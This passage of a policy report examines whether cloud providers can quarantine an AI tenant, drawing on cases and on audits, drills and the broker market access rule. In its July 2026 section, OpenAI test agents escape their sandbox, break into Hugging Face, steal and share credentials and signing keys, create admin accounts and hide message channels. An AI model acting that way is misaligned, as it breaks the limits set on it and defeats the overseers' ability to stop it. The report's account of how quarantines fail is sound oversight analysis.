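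Microsoft took longer to decide and imposed a narrower cutoff. The Guardian published allegations about a unit of the Israel Defense Forces on August 6, 2025, and Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He presented this as a company's decision about whom to serve, not a government's. According to SecurityWeek, the review found that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud and AI products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians.

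Microsoft cut off "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", according to Smith's message, quoted in *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025). IMOD is Israel's Ministry of Defense, and Azure groups a customer's resources into subscriptions. By listing subscriptions, Microsoft could stop one military unit's storage and AI services without cutting off the whole ministry.

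It was harder for Microsoft to find out what the customer was doing than to cut it off. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" under its privacy commitments to customers. Such commitments may keep a provider from learning that it has a reason to stop a tenant, even when it has the technical means to do so.

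The unit also had seven weeks to prepare. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's report that the unit planned to move its data to AWS. If Microsoft disabled the subscriptions in its standard way, which leaves stored data retrievable, the unit could have kept copying files after the cutoff. The surveillance may have continued after the decision ended Microsoft's part in it.

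Both companies already had the administrative means a quarantine order would require. Their contracts let them stop serving a customer, managers could make the decision, and the account systems kept each customer's services separate. Parler's suspension also survived an early court challenge.

Neither case was much of a technical test. Neither customer is known to have tried to keep its machines running, and in both cases the provider did not have to stop a program spread over hundreds of bare metal nodes. A hosted AI service is especially easy to withdraw because the provider only has to stop accepting the customer's requests.

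### The accidental deletion at UniSuper

In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a large part of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, although nobody had ordered the deletion. About 615,000 people have retirement savings with UniSuper, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the mistake to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper and left one field blank. The software defaulted to a one-year term, followed by automatic deletion. Google normally notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper got no notice because it had not requested this one.

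The deletion affected only one customer, UniSuper, and only one of its several private clouds, in one region. Early coverage, including HITB's *"Unprecedented" Google Cloud event wipes out customer account and its backups*, reported that UniSuper's account and backups were also deleted, but Google's later statement contradicts this. The account survived, as did the backups stored with Google in the same region. UniSuper used those backups and third-party backup software to recover.

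Recovery was still slow. Members couldn't reach UniSuper's online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. HITB reports full restoration on May 15, 13 days after the trouble began.

This deletion would have passed a regulator's test that looked only at the effect on neighbors, so the regulator would also need to check that the provider is stopping the right tenant. Ordinary customers get a warning and can object, but a provider can't warn the target of an emergency quarantine, so someone else has to catch the error. A second employee could compare the legal name in the order with the list of accounts before anyone runs the command. The command should also not run if a field is blank.

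UniSuper's case is also a good reason to start with steps the provider can reverse. Cutting power to the wrong tenant's training job loses some of that tenant's work, but deleting the tenant's storage may destroy the checkpoints the job would resume from.

Google Cloud caused another outage on May 20, 2026, when it blocked the account of Railway, a cloud provider. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the block took Railway offline. Companies that ran their services on Railway would have gone offline too, just as a reseller's customers would if the reseller were quarantined.

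### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not carry out the order precisely, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The case differs from quarantining a tenant in a shared cluster because the order applied to the models' users, and the machines could keep running Anthropic's other models.

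The order took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic shut off all customers to make sure it complied.

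Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) notes that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. The new order was harder to apply because a foreign national can live in the United States and pay with an American credit card. Anthropic could have asked users for passports, but it said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

The government had first tried persuasion. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline passed, and Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four hours and 40 minutes later. Anthropic's executives were arguing their case to officials that day, so the delay doesn't measure how quickly the company can switch off a model.

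Anthropic also had to involve other companies. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its hosted service, and LBC reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions". AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage-tracking page. Other models on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, stayed available. Amazon could block some models and not others because each request to a hosted service specifies a model. Amazon wouldn't have that information for a model that a tenant runs on bare metal.

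Anthropic and Amazon could cut off the affected models but could not limit the cutoff to the people the order covered. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, so American users whom the order never covered went without it for more than two weeks.

An order to a cloud provider could go wrong in the same way. If the order identified its targets by something the provider doesn't record, such as a company's ultimate owner or whether a customer is training a very large model, the provider would have to guess, and heavy fines for disobedience would encourage it to cut off too many tenants. A regulator can avoid this by naming the customer, or by requiring providers to collect the relevant information in advance, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

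### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for answers to the test. OpenAI ran both the agents and the research environment, so it was in effect both provider and tenant. It had to find every workload involved, stop them all and revoke their access, which is much of what a quarantine requires.

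The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes a longer Hugging Face report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over its package mirror, takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
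| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9–13 | Agents carry out the attack, which ends after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
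| July 23 | Staff report that all workloads using the main model's family have stopped |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and stops one more checkpoint from the same family |

Human judgment caused the first delays, and a better off switch would not have prevented them. In June, staff correctly traced the alert to the hacking test but let the test continue. In July, they repaired the mirror and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

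The response on July 19 was also slow compared with the speed of the software. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. Over the following night, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages.

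The checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29 illustrates the inventory problem. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down six days earlier, even though OpenAI owned the model, kept the records and had strong reason to be thorough. They may have missed this copy because it had little traffic. A cloud provider would have a harder search if a hostile tenant were hiding its workloads.

OpenAI's containment also affected far more than the agents responsible. On July 20 it initially blocked outbound network access for every workload in that research environment, and it later removed the package mirror from the environment. Other research there must have suffered, although OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The broad cut was probably right because the agents were sharing credentials and messages, but a cloud provider that did the same would have disconnected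 all its tenants.

OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Both measures are sensible, and the need for them suggests that in July even OpenAI had no quick, dependable way to stop one class of its own workloads.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but the company didn't connect them or treat them as urgent during the attack. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about four and a half days after their first. Hugging Face then closed the weakness they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials, and began replacing other credentials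 as a precaution.

Representatives Lieu and Moran cited this intrusion as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reporting only for incidents outside structured testing, and this one began in a test.

### Credentials that outlast the workload

Switching off every machine that ran OpenAI's agents would have stopped them from making new decisions, but it would not have canceled the credentials they had collected. An access token usually works for whoever presents it, from any computer, until it expires or its issuer revokes it. OpenAI could revoke credentials for its own systems, but only Hugging Face could revoke the ones for its private network, code and internal messaging.

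On July 10 one of the agents also posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the agents' message board in the package mirror, where agents in other tests could get them. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Stopping only the agent that found a credential would therefore have achieved little.

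Signing keys are even more dangerous because whoever holds one can create new credentials. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package mirror. The earlier agents did not need to be running. To prevent this, a provider has to replace the key itself, because anyone who holds it can make new credentials after the old ones are revoked.

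Some of the activity had also moved onto machines that OpenAI didn't control. The agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal's own infrastructure remained secure. In Modal's records, the program belonged to an innocent customer. OpenAI couldn't switch it off, and Modal could have done so only by interrupting that customer's work. According to Forlini, OpenAI's models entered four accounts on four outside services.

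A provider facing a similar workload would have to find out which outside credentials the workload held and warn the organizations that issued them. The provider therefore has a reason to keep evidence, because if it cuts the power before recording what is in memory, it may never learn whom to warn. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an account that the agents used for storage, which helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

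The containment dates come mostly from the two companies, which both had reputations to protect. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they studied how the agents behaved, not how well the shutdown worked. OpenAI does admit several embarrassing delays and omissions, which makes its account more believable.

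### Why the cases don't give a success rate

The published times look comparable but measure different things. UniSuper is not in the table because nobody decided to delete its private cloud.

| Case | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Amazon's letter | The suspension | About a day |
| Israeli military unit | The Guardian's article | Microsoft's announcement | 50 days |
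| Anthropic's models | The written directive | Users lose access | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | The July 19 alert | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | The July 19 alert | OpenAI stops the last checkpoint it found | 10 days |

Most of this time was spent investigating, arguing, giving notice or searching. None of the figures measures how long a machine took to stop after someone gave the command, which could have been seconds.

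Few cases are public, and those few are unusual. A provider has no reason to announce that it suspended a fraudulent account without trouble, while the loss of a pension fund's systems makes international news. This makes providers look clumsier than they are. But providers might also never disclose quarantines that failed, which could hide some of their mistakes. Internal records of a few thousand routine suspensions, listing any machines that each one missed, would be much better evidence than several more famous cases.

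No provider in these cases halted a tenant's large training job. The closest example is OpenAI's decision on July 25 to stop training its research model and everything derived from it. OpenAI owned the model and ran the environment, so no separate customer was trying to keep the training going.

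## Proof a regulator could accept

A regulator needs evidence about a provider's records, settings and conduct in an emergency to rely on its claim that it can quarantine a tenant. Certificates mostly cover procedures. Configuration checks and attestation cover the settings of known machines. Drills can test the whole process, but usually under easier conditions than a hostile tenant would create.

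### Certificates

Many cloud customers ask their provider for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the provider's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

The *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA, include several things that a quarantine needs, such as an inventory of systems and data, the removal of old credentials, and the ability to isolate unrelated parts of the network from each other. Most of this detail appears as "points of focus", which guide the auditor but are not separate requirements.

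The criteria also call for procedures for containing security incidents, but they define an incident by its threat to the provider's own objectives. A paying customer that trains an illegal model may not threaten those objectives. The periodic tests that the criteria describe are of recovery plans, so a provider can pass them by restoring systems, without showing that it can shut down one customer's systems.

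According to KPMG, a provider's management specifies the commitments that its SOC 2 examination covers and designs the controls. A provider that has never promised to stop a tenant within ten minutes can therefore get a clean report even if it can't do so. A regulator could change this by requiring the promise, which the auditor would then have to test.

ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. The company chooses which controls apply and must justify leaving any out. A companion standard, described in EVS's *ISO/IEC 27017:2026* (2026), gives guidance for cloud services. Its second edition took effect in July 2026. The standard includes a control on keeping tenants' virtual environments apart, but neither standard requires a provider to demonstrate that it can stop a tenant on demand.

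FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, comes closest to testing the boundary between tenants. Its *Penetration Test Guidance* requires two relevant attacks, one from a tenant's account into the provider's management system and one from one tenant to another. According to Coalfire, which carries out these assessments, the tester receives a sample tenant account with the highest privileges a customer can have. For the attack between tenants, Schellman, another assessor, asks for two separate environments and tries to reach the data in one from the other.

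A pass means a skilled tester found no way from one tenant into another in the time allowed. This is much better evidence of separation than a written procedure, but it doesn't show whether the provider can stop a workload that someone is trying to keep running. FedRAMP could also test this at modest cost, since the tester already has a privileged account.

### Configuration checks and attestation

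An inspector could read the partition keys on every backend port, the routing tables on every switch and the trust mode of every DPU, then compare them with the provider's list of who rents which machine. This check would have caught the default partitions that SemiAnalysis's testers found still active. With the right software it would take minutes, so a provider could run it every hour and send the results to the regulator.

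The results describe settings at one moment, and a tenant or a careless engineer could change them a minute later. The results are also only as trustworthy as whoever collects them. Attestation helps with the problem of trust because the provider's staff can't copy the key that signs each machine's record of its software. A regulator could use it to confirm that a server started with the approved hypervisor, or that a DPU started with the software that enforces the provider's network rules.

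Each attestation covers only the machine that signs it. If a provider sends 1,019 valid attestations but forgets a 1,020th machine, the attestations won't reveal the omission. They also won't reveal a second account in a subsidiary's name, a valid access token or a copy of the model at another company. A regulator can catch some omissions by comparing the attestations with a separate count, such as the number of servers drawing power. If 1,024 servers are drawing power, the provider has to explain why five have no attestation.

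Chips could also help confirm a halt. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for calculations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic, so a counter that stopped rising would suggest the GPU had gone idle. But NVIDIA designed these counters for finding software faults, and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if someone has tampered with the chip. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

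Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. This standard makes sense for a long training run, because an inspector who finds a broken seal a week later can still order a halt. It is much less useful against model theft, because the model could have left the cluster within a minute of the tampering.

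### What drills can establish

In a realistic drill, the regulator would rent machines as an ordinary customer, using several accounts and perhaps a reseller. It would start harmless programs that send a signal to an outside computer every second, and run other jobs as a separate customer on the same cluster. The regulator would then order the provider, without warning, to quarantine the first customer. The time of the last signal would show how long the quarantine took, and the second customer's jobs would show whether it disrupted other customers.

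*Governing Through the Cloud* criticizes early AI rules for lacking a practical way to make robust spot checks. Surprise drills could be one, and they would be fairly cheap. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, 16 eight-GPU nodes would cost about $9,200 a day.

Suppose a provider passes every drill. If its true failure rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of no failures in n drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

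(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Drills without a failure | Estimate from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 4.95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.99% |

Twenty perfect drills are therefore consistent with a quarantine that fails about one time in seven. Bringing the bound below 5% takes at least 59 perfect drills. At one drill a week, a provider would need more than a year to complete 59 and almost six years for 300.

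The regulator has to fix the number of drills beforehand and count every failure. If one drill fails, the provider needs 93 drills in total, instead of 59, to bring the bound below 5%. Stopping after a lucky run, or dismissing a failure as a mistake in the test, invalidates the calculation. If the provider repairs the fault, the count should probably start again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

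Small tenants also make poor stand-ins for large ones. In 59 drills with 128 nodes each, the provider would send

59 × 128 = 7,552

power commands. If all of them worked, the upper bound on the failure rate for each node would be about 0.04%, assuming that nodes fail independently. That sounds excellent, but a tenant with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 nodes. At a failure rate of 0.04%, the chance of stopping all of them at the first attempt would be

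0.9996¹²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%,

and about five nodes would typically keep running. The provider would need to find those nodes and try again, so the drills should also test how well it notices its own failures.

Shared causes of failure weaken the statistics further. Twenty drills in one week use the same software version, staff and records. If a certificate expires the following month and locks the staff out of the control plane, every quarantine will fail until someone renews it, and the drills will have given no warning. Spreading drills over different sites, seasons and software versions makes them more informative, but makes a single failure rate harder to interpret.

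A hostile tenant can do more damage because it can look for the conditions in which quarantine fails. Suppose a provider always overlooks nodes waiting for repair, and 2% of randomly arranged drills include one. The chance that 59 drills would all miss the fault is

0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 30%.

If reporting a node fault can make the quarantine fail, a tenant that knew this could make it fail every time by reporting a fault on one of its own nodes. The regulator should therefore also hire a red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, to try to keep one program running or get one file out during a quarantine. Red-team tests wouldn't give a failure rate, but they would probably reveal more flaws than the same number of routine drills.

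### Combining several layers

A regulator might instead test each control separately and calculate how well they work together. Suppose the provider has to close five paths to isolate a workload, and closes each one 99% of the time. If the paths fail independently, all five close with probability

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%.

A halt needs only one method to work on each node. Suppose the provider has three, each of which fails 5% of the time: terminating the VM, switching off the server through its BMC, and switching off its outlet at the rack. If they are independent, all three fail with probability

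0.05³ = 0.000125,

or once in 8,000 attempts.

Now suppose all three commands pass through one control plane, which is unavailable 1% of the time. The chance of failure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101,

or about once in 99 attempts. The halt is now about 80 times as likely to fail, although each method on its own is almost as good as before. Adding a fourth command through the same control plane would change almost nothing.

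It would help much more to take one method out of the control plane, for example by giving the rack's power strips their own network and passwords. The other two then fail together about 1.25% of the time, and the chance that the power strip fails as well is

0.0125 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006,

or once in 1,600 attempts. A regulator should ask which logins, networks and staff each method depends on before giving the provider credit for having several.

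Sharing a control plane can make isolation more reliable. If one program closes all five paths and either succeeds or fails completely, they all close 99% of the time instead of 95%. The best arrangement may be a single program that closes every path, plus a separate way to cut the power if it fails.

Both calculations assume that the provider knows which machines to act on. If its inventory misses one of the tenant's machines in 2% of quarantines, adding more power switches cannot raise the success rate above 98%. Sending a technician to unplug the servers also depends on having a complete list of the tenant's machines.

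### The market access rule for brokers

US stockbrokers must already control individual customers. Some brokers let trading firms send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, much as a cloud provider lets tenants run programs on its machines. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5 to limit the damage that such a customer, or the broker's own software, could do.

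The rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to set a credit or capital limit for each customer and reject orders that would exceed it. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, and allow only approved people and accounts to trade. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

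A narrow exception lets a broker assign some of the controls, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the people actually trading. The first broker remains responsible. A similar rule would suit cloud resellers.

The SEC's first case under the rule shows that an annual review can provide little assurance. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had no procedure for halting the system if it malfunctioned. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading and made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over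 $460 million.

Knight had assessed its controls before the accident, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. The chief executive had also signed the annual certificate, which said only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. He hadn't noticed the wording and believed he was certifying compliance. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

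Knight had a strong financial reason to be able to stop its system quickly. A cloud provider has a weaker one, because most of the harm from a failed quarantine would fall on other people. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that providers will build a reliable stop to protect themselves.

The case against another broker, Wedbush, is closer to the problem of bare metal tenants. The SEC (2014) found that about 80% of the customers to whom Wedbush gave direct access used trading software that Wedbush didn't run. Many could change or turn off the risk settings themselves. Wedbush had collected emails in which software suppliers wrongly stated that it had exclusive control of the settings. It had also watched demonstrations with test orders, but these showed only that certain settings were on at the time, not that they were on for any particular customer. The SEC announced that Wedbush admitted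 wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million.

A cloud provider would fail the same test if its tenants could switch off the DPU rules meant to contain them. "Direct and exclusive control" is a stronger requirement than anything in SB 1047 or the AI Kill Switch Act. An inspector could check it by logging in as a tenant with root access and trying to change the rules.

Brokers still break the rule after 15 years. In its guidance *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that rely on suppliers' controls they don't understand, fail to look at a customer's activity across several systems, or can't show what their annual review covered. It advises firms to test whether their automatic blocks work. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a recent settlement with an $85,000 fine for inadequate controls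 from November 2021 to April 2026.

That fine is less than an average broker spends on the rule in a year. The SEC's estimate in the Federal Register (2025) is that 500 brokers each spend 160 hours annually. With the hourly cost and the $20,500 for hardware and software that the Federal Register notice gives, this comes to

160 × $447.92 + $20,500 ≈ $92,000

per broker. A large AI cloud would probably spend much more, but customer-level control is clearly something a government can require of hundreds of companies.

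Brokers do have an easier job, because they can inspect each order and reject it before it reaches the exchange. A provider can't examine each calculation on a bare metal node. It can, however, set a limit on how much data each tenant may send out, and block anything above it automatically. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours to leave, instead of less than a minute. Tenants with a good reason to move more data could ask for a temporary increase. This would give the provider time to carry out a quarantine, as long as the tenant couldn't get around the limit by splitting the transfer among several accounts.

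### Choosing between quarantine and stricter conditions

A regulator has the strongest case for accepting tenant-level quarantine when the tenant rents whole nodes and the order is to halt the workload. The provider can cut power to those nodes without the tenant's help, and the regulator can check the result with a power meter. Stricter conditions would add cost and do little to fix the inventory, which is the main weakness.

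The case for requiring dedicated nodes is that they remove the worst problems of sharing a machine: container escapes into a neighbor's programs, covert channels, and power cuts that stop everyone on the node. But they don't secure the shared networks, storage or control plane.

Dedicated nodes would cost large tenants almost nothing, since most already have them. A tenant that needs one of the seven partitions on a GPU would have to take over a server with

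8 × 7 = 56

of them. At Patel and Nishball's price, it would tie up about $283,000 worth of equipment instead of about $5,000 worth. Many students, startups and small companies would have to give up renting GPUs or move to a provider outside the rule.

If a regulator limited the requirement to customers it considers risky, it would miss some of the tenants for whom the requirement matters most, because someone running a stolen model will try to look like an ordinary small customer.

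A fallback avoids most of that burden. Tenants would agree in their contracts that the provider may shut down a larger part of the cluster if it can't confirm a quarantine by a deadline. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 1,024-node cluster, in which the target has 128 whole nodes and five partitions on three shared nodes.

| Action | When the provider would take it | Effect on other tenants |
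|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the target | On receiving the order | None if it works |
| Cut power to the three shared nodes | It can't confirm that the target's programs there have stopped | Up to 163 other partitions stop |
| Disconnect the cluster from the internet | It can't confirm that the target's network paths are closed | Services go offline, but most training continues |
| Cut power to the whole cluster | It can't find or stop the workload | The other 896 nodes stop |

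Shutting down the whole cluster has one great advantage, which is that it also stops accounts the provider has forgotten, as long as they are in the same cluster. The direct cost is easy to estimate. If the other 896 nodes stop for a day, their tenants lose

896 × 8 × 24 = 172,032

The fallback would take about 172,000 GPU-hours, worth about $516,000 at $3 each. If one quarantine in 20 needs it, the average cost is about $26,000 per order. Lost training progress would add to that, and these figures also leave out harm to users, such as a hospital that loses a diagnostic tool.

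For most shared clusters, a fallback is probably a better requirement than dedicated nodes because it disrupts other tenants only when a quarantine fails. But it works only if officials are willing to use it, and they may hesitate to stop the workloads of hundreds of uninvolved customers. A hostile tenant could choose a cluster that hospitals depend on for that reason. Providers should therefore tell customers about the fallback before they sign, and require those running critical services to keep a working copy at another site.
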